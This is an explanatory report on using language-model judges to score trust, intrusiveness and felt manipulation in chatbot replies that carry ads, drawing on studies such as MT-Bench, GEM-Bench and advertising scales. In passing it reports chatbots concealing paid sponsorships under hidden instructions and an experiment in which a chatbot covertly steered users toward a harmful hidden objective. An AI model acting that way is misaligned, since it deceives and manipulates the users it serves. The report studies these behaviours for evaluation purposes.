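# Language-model judges and the measurement of trust, intrusiveness and felt manipulation in chatbot replies

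## How a language model scores chatbot replies, and why advertising makes it harder

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, compare or classify a chatbot's replies. Developers use judges to compare versions of a product, and researchers use them to grade far more replies than they could pay people to read. Most of this grading concerns general quality, such as which of two answers is more helpful or accurate.

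In 2026, some of the most widely used chatbots began showing advertisements. This raises a different kind of question, about whether users still trust the reply, find the advertisement intrusive, or feel manipulated, in the sense that the reply seemed to steer them unfairly. The answers are facts about the user, but a language-model judge receives only text.

### What a judge receives and returns

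The judge's prompt normally contains the conversation so far, the reply being judged, and a rubric of written questions and scoring levels. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot what to cook tonight with chicken thighs, a lemon and half an hour. The chatbot gives a decent recipe, but between the second and third steps it adds that TansyBox, a meal-kit brand, delivers the same dish with everything measured out, at half price for anyone who orders tonight. This is a sponsored reply, meaning a chatbot reply that contains paid promotion, whether labelled or not. The promotion in this example is unlabelled.

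An evaluator can ask the judge for a score, using a rubric such as "How far would the user trust this reply, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely)?" with a line describing each level. For a reply that gives a recipe and promotes a product, the judge might return a 3 and comment that the recipe is sound but the promotion is out of place.

The evaluator can instead ask the judge to compare two replies. The judge gets a second reply with the same recipe but the TansyBox sentence moved to the end, and either picks the reply the user would trust more or marks a tie.

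The remaining form is classification, in which the judge labels whether a feature is present. For example, it might label a reply as recommending a product the user did not ask about, not disclosing a payment, and pressing the user with a deadline, although the text does not show whether the deadline is real.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots (10 chatbots make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225). Single scores scale better, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. In the same paper, showing the judge a reference answer cut GPT-4's grading failures on maths questions from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. This method isn't available for judging trust, which has no correct answer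 to show the judge.

Small decisions about how a judge is set up can greatly change the result. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) re-ran an earlier experiment in which chatbots played a travel assistant whose hidden instructions named certain airlines as sponsors. A judge then classified the replies, for instance by whether they concealed the sponsorship. In the first attempt, the judge also saw the chatbot's private reasoning, which some models write before answering and the user never reads. This reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the instructions, and the judge counted them as disclosure. Measured concealment was 3%, against about 96% in the original study. A second mistake was to cap the judge's output at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). One judge used up this limit on its own reasoning before giving a verdict, and the measured rate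 of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%. The original paper's description of its method specified neither setting.

### Where the method came from

Several groups were trying out LLM judges in early 2023, but the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and the first systematic study come from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 also voted, and it agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper's main claim, that agreement is over 80%, "the same level of agreement between humans", is based on these figures.

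That figure is dated because it describes a 2023 judge. It also comes from comparing chatbots as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained for conversation, and it excludes ties, which included cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Excluding ties removed 484 of 1,343 comparisons. When they are included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, much less often than the original figure suggests, though still about as often as people agreed with each other (63%). Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the chatbots, from about 70% for close rivals to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. In tests of advertising, agreement is probably near the low end of that range, since the two replies may differ by a single sentence.

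The voters were also judging which answer was better overall. The authors say that their study "largely neglects safety" and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. They expected that a modified prompt would let judges assess honesty and harmlessness too, but did not test this.

The researchers tested the judges for bias. When two very similar answers changed places, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, mostly because the judges favoured whichever answer came first. A judge's swap error is the share of its verdicts that don't follow the replies when they change places. To test for length bias, the researchers padded 23 answers by restating their lists in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. A plug for a meal kit also adds words, so a judge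 with this bias could reward the sentence that annoys the user. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but the researchers thought they had too little data to establish whether models favour their own output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work.

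### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

ChatGPT is the largest case. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The ads carry a "sponsored" label and are visually separate from the answer, which OpenAI says advertisers cannot influence. In an example close to the dinner case, OpenAI says someone researching recipes may see ads for meal kits or grocery delivery.

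The programme grew quickly. In October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers, on a product with more than 1.2 billion weekly users; The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a new format, a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors.

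Google has put ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reported that in October Google extended them to 10 more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions, and promised to label them clearly. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, described sponsored carousels of phones and phone cases after two turns of the same conversation. The labels may be less clear than promised. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, looked at screenshots of an apparent test that mixed paid and unpaid listings under a line reading "Sponsored" and "All products", and could not tell whether the second group was paid. Adegbola (2026), in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*, reported in December that Google also plans to put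 ads in its separate Gemini app.

For the other large products, Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compiled the official positions as of May 2026:

- Microsoft Copilot shows ads below the reply, and an "ad voice" introduces them by explaining their connection to the conversation.
- Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, can have ads above, below and in some markets inside them.
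- Perplexity displays product cards but says advertisers cannot pay to appear among them.
- Meta may use conversations with its assistant to target ads elsewhere, and has disclosed no paid placement in the chat itself.
- Anthropic has said Claude will stay free of ads.

The main deployed systems keep ads visibly separate from the generated answer, at least officially. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT by default has no access to the ads shown with its replies. An ad that isn't in the reply text will also be missing from the judge's prompt unless the evaluator adds it. A judge could therefore flag no problem with the chicken recipe even though the user sees a meal-kit ad below it.

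Much of the research concerns the TansyBox arrangement, in which the promotion is written into the reply. *GEM-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an ad-injected response and argues that earlier LLM judges fail to capture aspects of the user's experience such as trust. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) explains why such ads are harder to deal with, using mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about well-being. In one, a clearly recognizable mattress ad sits below the answer. In another, the answer itself suggests a "refreshing Pepsi". If the chatbot already has information that the user likes Pepsi, that sentence could be a paid plug or an honest suggestion, and a judge with only the transcript cannot tell which.

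People often miss such ads, as Qiu and Mei note from earlier experiments. If the person cooking dinner skims past the TansyBox sentence, they will report no intrusion. A judge instructed to look for promotion will find the sentence and may mark the reply as intrusive, which would describe the text accurately but not that user's experience.

### Whose rating counts as the human answer

Checking an LLM judge requires human ratings, which are of two kinds. A participant rating comes from the person who had the conversation, who knows whether they wanted a shopping suggestion and whether they noticed one. A reader rating comes from someone who only reads the reply or the transcript afterwards and has to guess both. An LLM judge also has only the text, so it has to infer them too.

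Zheng and colleagues collected judgements from both readers and participants. The readers were 58 labellers who judged answers to questions the researchers had written, and the participants were visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots and voted on the replies. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the readers 85% of the time and with the participants 87% of the time. The two sets used different questions and chatbots, so the comparison is loose, but whether the rater was a reader or a participant seems to have mattered little for general preference.

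It would be risky to assume the same for advertising. A reader can judge a recipe about as well as the cook can, but an ad in the reply interrupts only the cook. Company figures cannot replace published ratings either. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not say what the metrics were.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, the simplest statistic, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Guessing can easily inflate it, because raters who guess will also agree some of the time.

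Rank correlation measures whether two raters' scores put the replies in the same order. It runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). If people rank four replies and a judge swaps the top two, Spearman's correlation, the usual version, is 0.8. A judge that scores every reply one point too high still gets a 1, so rank correlation can support the claim that one reply earns more trust than another, but not that trust is high.

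Split-half reliability is calculated from the human ratings alone. The researcher randomly splits the ratings in half, averages each half for every reply, and checks how closely the two sets of averages match. If they match poorly, the human averages are noisy, and a judge's failure to agree with them is weak evidence that the judge is inaccurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for chance:

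kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each look at 100 replies and call 90 of them "fine" and 10 "manipulative". If they chose at random at those rates, they would both say "fine" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "manipulative" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Suppose they agree on 86 replies.

| | Rater B: fine | Rater B: manipulative | Total |
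|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: fine | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Rater A: manipulative | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It is so low because, as the table shows, rater B picks out only three of the ten replies that rater A calls manipulative. Almost all of the 86% agreement comes from replies that neither rater calls manipulative. If both raters had split the replies evenly between the two labels, the same 86% would have given a kappa of 0.72, so kappas are hard to compare between collections with very different shares of manipulative replies.

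In the travel experiment, Maier and colleagues ran three judges (gpt-oss-120b, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, all well behind the best models of late 2026) over the same 1,000 replies. On whether a reply brought up the sponsored airline, kappa between any two judges was at least 0.78. On whether it concealed the sponsorship, kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. The highest value was for gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, which labelled 34% and 33% of replies as concealing the sponsorship. A kappa of 0.56 at those rates means that the two judges disagreed on roughly one reply in five, although their totals were nearly the same. Even the measured rate at which the chatbots recommended the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the judge.

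Those figures measure agreement between one model and another. Maier and colleagues report that the best judge in earlier work, Llama-3 70B, reached agreement of about 0.65 to 0.70 with human raters on factual questions, but below 0.20 on more interpretive ones.

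## What trust, intrusiveness and felt manipulation are, and how people report them

Trust, intrusiveness and felt manipulation are interpretive questions, the kind on which language-model judges and people agree least. Researchers in management, engineering and advertising studied all three long before chatbots existed. An evaluator who wants to know what a judge's score means has to start with these researchers' definitions and questionnaires.

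### What people say worries them about ads in chatbots

For *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, about ten months before ChatGPT began testing ads. Most (56.3%) expected ads in chatbot replies within a year. Only two (4.2%) rated such ads acceptable, while 64.6% rated them unacceptable.

Respondents also described their concerns in their own words. Over 37.5% of the answers mentioned trust and objectivity, 20.8% mentioned false or invented claims about the product, and 12.5% mentioned relevance and a smooth experience. One person wrote that with hidden ads "we often fail to notice their existence, leading to unconscious biased choices".

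The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the 64.6% could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Most respondents were also probably imagining these ads rather than remembering them. The list of worries is more useful than the percentages. The worry about objectivity concerns trust, and the one about relevance is close to intrusiveness. The worry about hidden ads is harder to measure with a questionnaire, because it concerns an influence that people couldn't report afterwards.

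### Trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because they expect it to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor it. Trust in this sense requires having something to lose. It is an attitude, which the paper distinguishes from behaviour that only looks trusting. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, or because there is no alternative. Similarly, someone who keeps using a free chatbot doesn't necessarily trust it.

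In their model, trust depends partly on the person's general propensity to trust and partly on three perceptions of the other party:

- Ability is competence in a particular domain.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the person good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable. A party that pursues profit at all costs would score low, unless the person accepts that principle.

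A user can judge a chatbot well on one of these perceptions and badly on another, which matters for sponsored replies. In the dinner example, the recipe is just as good with the TansyBox sentence in it, so the user has no reason to doubt the chatbot's ability. But a user who notices the promotion may doubt the chatbot's benevolence, because it seems to be working for someone else, and its integrity, if they think a chatbot should disclose payments.

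Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that benevolence gains weight as the two parties get to know each other, but they did not test this in the paper. If it holds for chatbots, a trust rating taken after one reply will give too little weight to perceived benevolence, which advertising is most likely to damage.

The model describes people in organisations and applies only to parties that seem to act with volition. It is unclear whether a chatbot qualifies, and a user may really be trusting the company behind it. Some questionnaires about automation cover both the system and its developers. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists the 19 items of a scale by Körber. They include whether the system works reliably and whether its developers are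 trustworthy and take the user's well-being seriously. A sponsored reply could lower users' ratings of the developers without changing their ratings of the system.

The trust scale researchers use most often for AI is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven express trust, for instance that the system is dependable, and five express distrust, for instance that it is deceptive. According to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the scale's developers tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

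Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on AI systems in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They recruited US residents online and kept the answers of 1,485. Each person watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly. The truthful chatbot answered basic questions correctly (a mouse is smaller than an elephant) and the untruthful one got them wrong (50 is bigger than 5,000). Average trust was 4.57 for the truthful chatbot and 2.00 for the untruthful one, and average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81, respectively.

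Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the reverse of trust because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker relationship, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted their data better than a single score, although the two-score model missed one of the fit thresholds they had set in advance. If they are right, a user can find a chatbot dependable and be wary of it at the same time. A judge that returns a single trust score from 1 to 5 cannot record this.

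### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward something, and trustworthiness is whether that thing deserves the trust. Someone who takes the TansyBox sentence for a friendly tip will trust the chatbot as much as before, even though the sentence is a paid placement. Conversely, a user who sees a labelled meal-kit ad below an honest recipe may start to wonder whether a sponsor picked the ingredients, and trust the recipe less than it deserves.

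Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. A high trust score is therefore desirable only if the reply is trustworthy, since an advertiser could also raise the score by hiding the promotion better.

Establishing trustworthiness takes a different kind of evidence. Qiu and Mei argue that commercial influence is trustworthy only if outsiders can attribute it, measure it and contest it, and if it serves the user's welfare. They define the influence itself as a difference between two probabilities, for the same user in the same context:

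influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

Suppose the chatbot would suggest TansyBox in 3 of 100 such dinner conversations without a deal, and in 40 of 100 with one. The deal's influence is then 37 percentage points. Measuring it requires running the chatbot many times with the deal and many times without it. Neither a language-model judge nor a person can work out the figure from a single reply.

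### Intrusiveness

*Measuring the Intrusiveness of Advertisements* (Li, Edwards and Lee, 2002) defines intrusiveness as a psychological reaction to ads that interfere with what a person is thinking about. Because intrusiveness is a reaction rather than a property of the ad, the same ad can be intrusive to one person and not to another. The paper also distinguishes intrusiveness from irritation, the feeling that may follow, and from avoidance, which is what people do in response.

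In Li and colleagues' questionnaire, respondents complete the sentence "When the ad was shown, I thought it was ..." by rating seven adjectives, including "distracting", "forced" and "interfering", from 1 to 7. The researchers started with eleven adjectives. They showed pop-up ads to 87 students who were reading articles on a website, and dropped three adjectives (such as "voluntary") that did not fit with the others. They then showed television commercials and magazine ads to 57 people and dropped "bothersome". On the final scale, television commercials averaged 3.42 and magazine ads 2.99, consistent with earlier research suggesting that people find television commercials more intrusive.

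The wording is suitable only if the respondent noticed an ad. That is a reasonable assumption for a pop-up or a labelled ad below a ChatGPT answer, but not for one unlabelled promotional sentence in a recipe. Asking about "the ad" reveals that there was one. If researchers ask about the whole reply instead, they can't tell whether a high score refers to the promotion or to a long-winded introduction.

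### Felt manipulation

The standard questionnaire for felt manipulation measures "inferences of manipulative intent", Campbell's 1995 term for a consumer's inference that an advertiser is trying to persuade by unfair or inappropriate means. *Multidimensional Perception of Manipulation Scale Validation and Its Impact on Satisfaction* (Berthiaume, Rajaobelina and Ricard, 2024) describes the questionnaire's six items and later adaptations. In one original item, respondents rate whether the way the ad tries to persuade people seems acceptable. In a version for shops, they rate whether the atmosphere is fair and whether it tries to manipulate customers in ways they dislike. This version could easily be adapted to chatbots by replacing "atmosphere" with "reply", but the result would need testing, because Scharowski and colleagues warn that any change of wording can undermine a scale.

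These items concern fairness. People can recognise a sales pitch without minding it, and many users might find a half-price offer acceptable. Berthiaume and colleagues object that the scale neglects what people did as a result and covers hardly any emotion beyond irritation. Using data from 225 consumers, they developed a 13-item alternative with cognitive, behavioural and affective parts. However, it is designed for shops, and its behavioural part covers actions such as buying something unnecessary, whereas a person who has just read one chatbot reply may not have done anything yet.

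Whether someone infers manipulation depends heavily on what they know. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, use "persuasion knowledge" for people's understanding of persuaders' goals and tactics and of how to cope with them. People use this knowledge to refine their attitudes to both the product and the marketer. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a reader's summary, describes their "change-of-meaning principle", that people respond differently to an action once they recognise it as a tactic. The cook who realises that "half price tonight" is a sales line may then see TansyBox, the chatbot and the rest of the recipe differently.

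This is especially a problem for LLM judges. A language model has probably been trained on more text about sales tactics than most users have read, so it could report manipulation that a typical user wouldn't feel.

### Feeling manipulated and being manipulated

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Under this definition, a user can be manipulated without feeling it, and the most effective manipulation may not be felt at all.

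Some people feel manipulated when nobody is trying to persuade them. Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020) report five studies in which consumers who were more motivated to make sense of their surroundings saw persuasion both where it existed and where it didn't. A user like this might be suspicious of a chatbot that recommends a frying pan only because the pan is good.

People can also be influenced without feeling manipulated. Asking people whether they intend to do something can change what they do, often without their knowing. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) ran four studies to test whether this happens because people don't see the question as an attempt to persuade them. An ad that a chatbot user overlooks could influence them in a similar way.

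The experiment by Smith and colleagues gives a clear reason not to use people's sense of being manipulated as a measure of actual manipulation. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some participants used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of the other participants, but they also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less well-intentioned. An evaluator who measured manipulation by participants' suspicion would have wrongly concluded that the warnings increased manipulation.

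The feeling can also be vague. In the preliminary interviews for the same study, one participant said they sensed that the chatbot was pushing them but did not know how. A questionnaire about fairness might detect this, but a question about which tactics the chatbot used would not.

### Construct validity and criterion validity

Construct validity is whether a score measures the quality it is named after. Criterion validity is whether the score predicts an outcome that matters, such as a purchase or continued use, and a score can have either kind of validity without the other.

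To check the construct validity of the intrusiveness scale, Li and colleagues compared it with an existing irritation scale, expecting the two to be related but distinct. The correlation for pop-up ads was 0.77, which fits that expectation but is high enough to leave some doubt about how well people tell intrusion and irritation apart, especially when they rate both in one sitting.

The researchers also recorded participants' screens, without telling them until afterwards, to see what they did with the pop-up. Intrusiveness had a correlation of only 0.27 with actions such as closing the ad early, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation (0.27 squared). Its correlation with how much of the ad people watched was 0.23, which was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues treated avoidance as further evidence of construct validity, but it is also the paper's closest test of criterion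 validity, and the result is weak. The true relationship could be stronger, since the study had only 59 recorded sessions and used four rough categories of behaviour.

Similarly, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues acknowledge in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that trust may not perfectly predict whether people rely on a technology. Scharowski and colleagues add that studies which only record reliance are not measuring trust. So if a judge's trust score predicted sales, it would be useful to an advertiser, but this wouldn't show that it measures trust, because the score might only reflect discounts.

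### What a judge's trust score would have to show

A judge's "trust score" measures trust only if it changes when people's trust changes. Comparing the truthful and untruthful chatbots is an easy test, because any judge that can check simple facts would rank them correctly. For advertising, a better test would keep the recipe identical and change only whether the chatbot seems to be on the user's side, for example by adding a paid recommendation. The evaluator would collect people's trust ratings for both versions and check whether the judge's scores change in the same direction and by a similar amount.

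A judge should not score a reply higher just for being more fluent, unless people also rate it higher. To test this, an evaluator can rewrite the recipe in smoother sentences with the same ingredients, steps and promotion. Polished writing may make people trust a reply more, so the evaluator needs human ratings of both versions, and the judge fails if its score rises by more than theirs. The 2023 judges that preferred padded answers would probably have done poorly on this test. Newer judges may do better, but each one needs checking.

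The score also has to be distinct from general liking, which is harder to demonstrate. A general impression of quality pulls people's ratings of separate qualities together (the halo effect), and the same may happen to a judge's ratings. Suppose that trust and liking correlate at 0.9 across a set of replies. A judge whose scores matched liking perfectly would also correlate at 0.9 with trust. The test set therefore has to include replies on which trust and liking differ, such as a charming answer with undisclosed promotion that people notice, and a curt answer with no promotion. The judge is measuring liking if its trust scores on those replies follow people's liking ratings rather than their trust ratings.

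People seem able to separate trust from at least some related feelings. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, average trust was 2.57 points lower for the untruthful chatbot on a seven-point scale, but viewers' positive emotions were only 0.29 points lower on a five-point scale. The emotion scale measured viewers' mood, not how much they liked the chatbot, so the result only partly shows whether people separate trust from related feelings.

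### What the text leaves out

The transcript of the dinner conversation shows part of the user's goal, because the user mentions the chicken, the lemon and the half hour, but it doesn't show whether the pan is already on the stove. In a study of pop-up ads, Edwards, Li and Lee identified two things that affect whether people perceive an ad as an interruption: how well it fits the task, and how hard they are concentrating when it appears. The TansyBox sentence might be welcome to someone planning next week's meals and maddening to someone halfway through cooking, even if both typed the same question.

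A user's circumstances and history are also missing from the conversation. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone planning a trip to New York, who might want a first-class flight after a bonus or a long-distance coach on a tight budget. The conversation may not show which applies, and it would not show that TansyBox once kept charging this user after they cancelled.

Stakes matter because Mayer and colleagues define trust as requiring something to lose. Viewers of the truthful chatbot in the video study rated the scenario's risk at about 8 out of 100, so their answers are limited evidence about trust in a chatbot that recommends a loan or a medicine. A single transcript also omits what happened before and after it, such as whether this was the fifth plug of the week or whether the chicken came out dry.

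But people who rate transcripts also lack most of this information. All 1,485 participants in the video study watched an interaction they hadn't taken part in, and the trust scale still separated the good systems from the bad ones. If researchers accept ratings like these, it seems unfair to reject a language-model judge for lacking the same information. Evaluators can also include the user's goal, budget and purchase history in the judge's prompt.

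Agreement with readers shows only that a judge can replace readers, who did not experience the interruption themselves. An evaluator can check how much this matters by asking participants to rate their own conversations, then having readers and the judge rate the transcripts. If the judge's ratings are further from the participants' than the readers' are, a better judge or rubric might reduce the difference. If both are about equally far off, the transcripts may not contain enough information, and the evaluator would need to collect more from the participants.

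## Scoring one reply for trust with a rubric

GEM-Bench, a benchmark Hu and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026, includes an LLM judge that scores sponsored replies for trust. Hu and colleagues also had people rate some of the same replies, which allows a partial check of the judge.

Hu and colleagues argue for a new judge because, they say, existing ones miss trust and the "jump-out feeling", the jolt of an ad breaking into a reply. In support, they cite *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), in which 179 people used chatbots with or without ads. The only judge in that study, GPT-4o, graded general quality, not trust. It scored the chatbot with ads lower in every category, while people rated a GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads above the ad-free version. This is weak evidence that judges get trust wrong, because the judge and the people answered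 different questions about different chatbots.

Hu and colleagues then propose another LLM judge as the remedy, with a rubric covering trust and interruption. This makes sense if earlier judges missed trust because their instructions left it out. A better rubric may not help much if language models can't infer what a user feels. To find out, one could score the same replies with an old general-quality prompt and with the new rubric, and see which scores come closer to people's trust ratings. Hu and colleagues compared people's ratings only with scores from the new rubric.

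### What the judge scores

The benchmark has 230 test questions. Ten are humanities questions from the set that Zheng and colleagues wrote, 100 are questions that real users asked chatbots about travel, recipes and software, and 120 are keyword searches for products such as slip-on shoes and Android tablets.

Two kinds of system write the replies. Ad-Chat, which Tang and colleagues built, puts the ad into the chatbot's hidden instructions, so the model writes the answer and the promotion together. Ad-LLM writes an ad-free answer first, finds a matching ad, and inserts it where it least disturbs the flow of the text. Hu and colleagues tested three versions of Ad-LLM. For their human study, they chose one that also rewrites the surrounding text so that the ad fits in.

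Hu and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini as the default judge and repeated the scoring with qwen-max, claude-3.5-haiku and kimi-k2. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer judges might behave differently.

The rubric has six metrics with two questions each:

| Metric | What the judge considers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the reply address the question? Is it factually correct? |
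| Naturalness | Does the ad interrupt the reader? Does it make the reply feel stiff or inauthentic? |
| Personality | Does the reply solve the user's problem? Is the chatbot too much of a salesman? |
| Trust | Is the reply credible, or would users suspect hidden motives? Does it seem biased towards a product? |
| Notice | Would users notice the product? How would they feel about it? |
| Click | Would users notice the link? Would they click on it? |

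Hu and colleagues derived these questions from comments written by participants in Tang and colleagues' study, so the questions at least reflect things that people complained about. But Tang and colleagues report that participants mostly turned against the ads only after they reached the items about ads in the questionnaire.

The interruption question is close to intrusiveness as Li and colleagues defined it. The trust metric is narrower than trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because it mostly concerns whether the ad arouses suspicion. Someone who suspects a hidden motive will usually doubt the reply's neutrality too, so answers to the two trust questions should rarely differ much. Both questions also overlap with the salesmanship question under personality, and with felt manipulation, which has no metric of its own.

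The notice metric is harder to interpret, because a low score can mean that users would overlook the product or that they would see it and dislike it. The judge's prompt also names the advertised product, so the score may not reflect whether users would notice the product without being told about it.

### How two ratings become one score

In the paper's description, the judge rates each question as bad, moderate or good, and a rule combines the two ratings.

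| Ratings on the two questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Bad and bad | 0 |
| Bad and moderate | 30 |
| Moderate and moderate | 60 |
| Bad and good | 60 |
| Good and moderate | Not defined |
| Good and good | 90 |

A reply that seems thoroughly credible but obviously biased therefore gets 60, the same as a reply that is middling on both. An evaluator who sees only the 60 can't tell whether to fix the bias or improve the whole reply.

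The rule gives no score for good plus moderate, and simple addition doesn't supply one. If bad is worth 0 and moderate 30, good has to be worth 60 for a bad and a good to total 60. But two goods would then total 120, and the rule gives 90.

If a better rating never lowers the score, a reply with one good and one moderate rating must score either 60 or 90. If it scores 60, raising one answer from moderate to good doesn't increase the score, and if it scores 90, a moderate doubt about bias doesn't reduce it. This matters because a decent reply with one mild plug would probably often get these ratings.

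The judge's prompt doesn't follow the rule. It contains both trust questions, but the judge returns a single category: highly credible, credible, somewhat credible or not credible. Hu and colleagues don't state which score goes with which category. The obvious guess is 90, 60, 30 and 0. Good plus moderate would then be worth 60, because "credible" covers replies with good credibility and minimal bias.

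However, that guess conflicts with the rule elsewhere. The accuracy prompt puts a reply that is moderate on both questions in the third of four categories, which would be worth 30, but the rule gives 60. The trust prompt also has no category for a reply with strong credibility and strong bias, so the score depends on which of the two the judge weights more heavily.

The trust prompt includes three sample replies with verdicts, which probably influence the judge at least as much as the definitions:

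- A balanced comparison of three laptops is highly credible.
- A reply that pushes a PC-cleaning program at "50% off today only" is not credible.
- A useful overview of restaurants in Paris, ending with a plug for a restaurant app with a special discount, is somewhat credible.

The TansyBox reply resembles the Paris sample in its structure and the PC-cleaning sample in its deadline. If the guess about the categories is right, a judge following these samples would probably give it 30 or 0. The prompt also directs the judge's attention to product mentions, "especially those with links", so the judge is unlikely to skim past the offer as the cook might.

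### The route to Sihlcity

In one example from Hu, Zhang and colleagues' *GEM Bench poster* (2026), a user asks how to get from Zürich Main Station to the Sihlcity mall. Ad-Chat mentions trams and buses in a single sentence, then recommends Megabus, which it describes as a budget intercity coach company, and links to the company's US website. Ad-LLM tells the user to take tram 13 or 14 to the Sihlcity stop, about 10 to 15 minutes away, then suggests the Citymapper app for live departure times and route planning. The poster labels the Megabus reply a "factual error" and the Citymapper reply "utility preserved".

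The two replies are easy to score for trust by hand. The Megabus reply mentions an intercity coach, which is no use for a trip across one city, so a user would wonder why the chatbot brought it up. Its credibility is therefore bad. Its perceived bias is also bad, or moderate for a lenient rater who gives it some credit for mentioning trams and buses first. The reply gets 0, or 30 from the lenient rater.

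The Citymapper reply seems credible and the app is relevant, but the reply still names and links to a single product. The rule doesn't define a score for good credibility with moderate bias, so this reply gets 60 or 90. The gap between the replies is anything from 30 to 90 points, depending on how the evaluator resolves these two doubts.

The ranking is clear either way, but the ad isn't the only reason for it. One reply gives directions and the other doesn't, so a judge that scored only helpfulness would rank them the same way. A better test would be to add the Megabus sentence to the reply with the tram directions and score it again.

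The judge has no tram map either, so wrong directions will look as credible in the transcript as correct ones. The user will discover the mistake when they try to catch the tram.

### How closely the judge matched people

For the human study, Hu and colleagues recruited 118 people and selected 20 questions, each with one reply from Ad-Chat and one from Ad-LLM. Each questionnaire covered ten of the questions and one of the six metrics. Participants saw the two replies side by side and rated both on a four-point scale. They rated the replies as readers, since they had not asked the questions themselves.

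After removing some questionnaires, the researchers had 3,140 ratings. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, while two halves of the human ratings correlated with each other at 0.84. The judge appears to agree with people nearly as well as people agree with one another.

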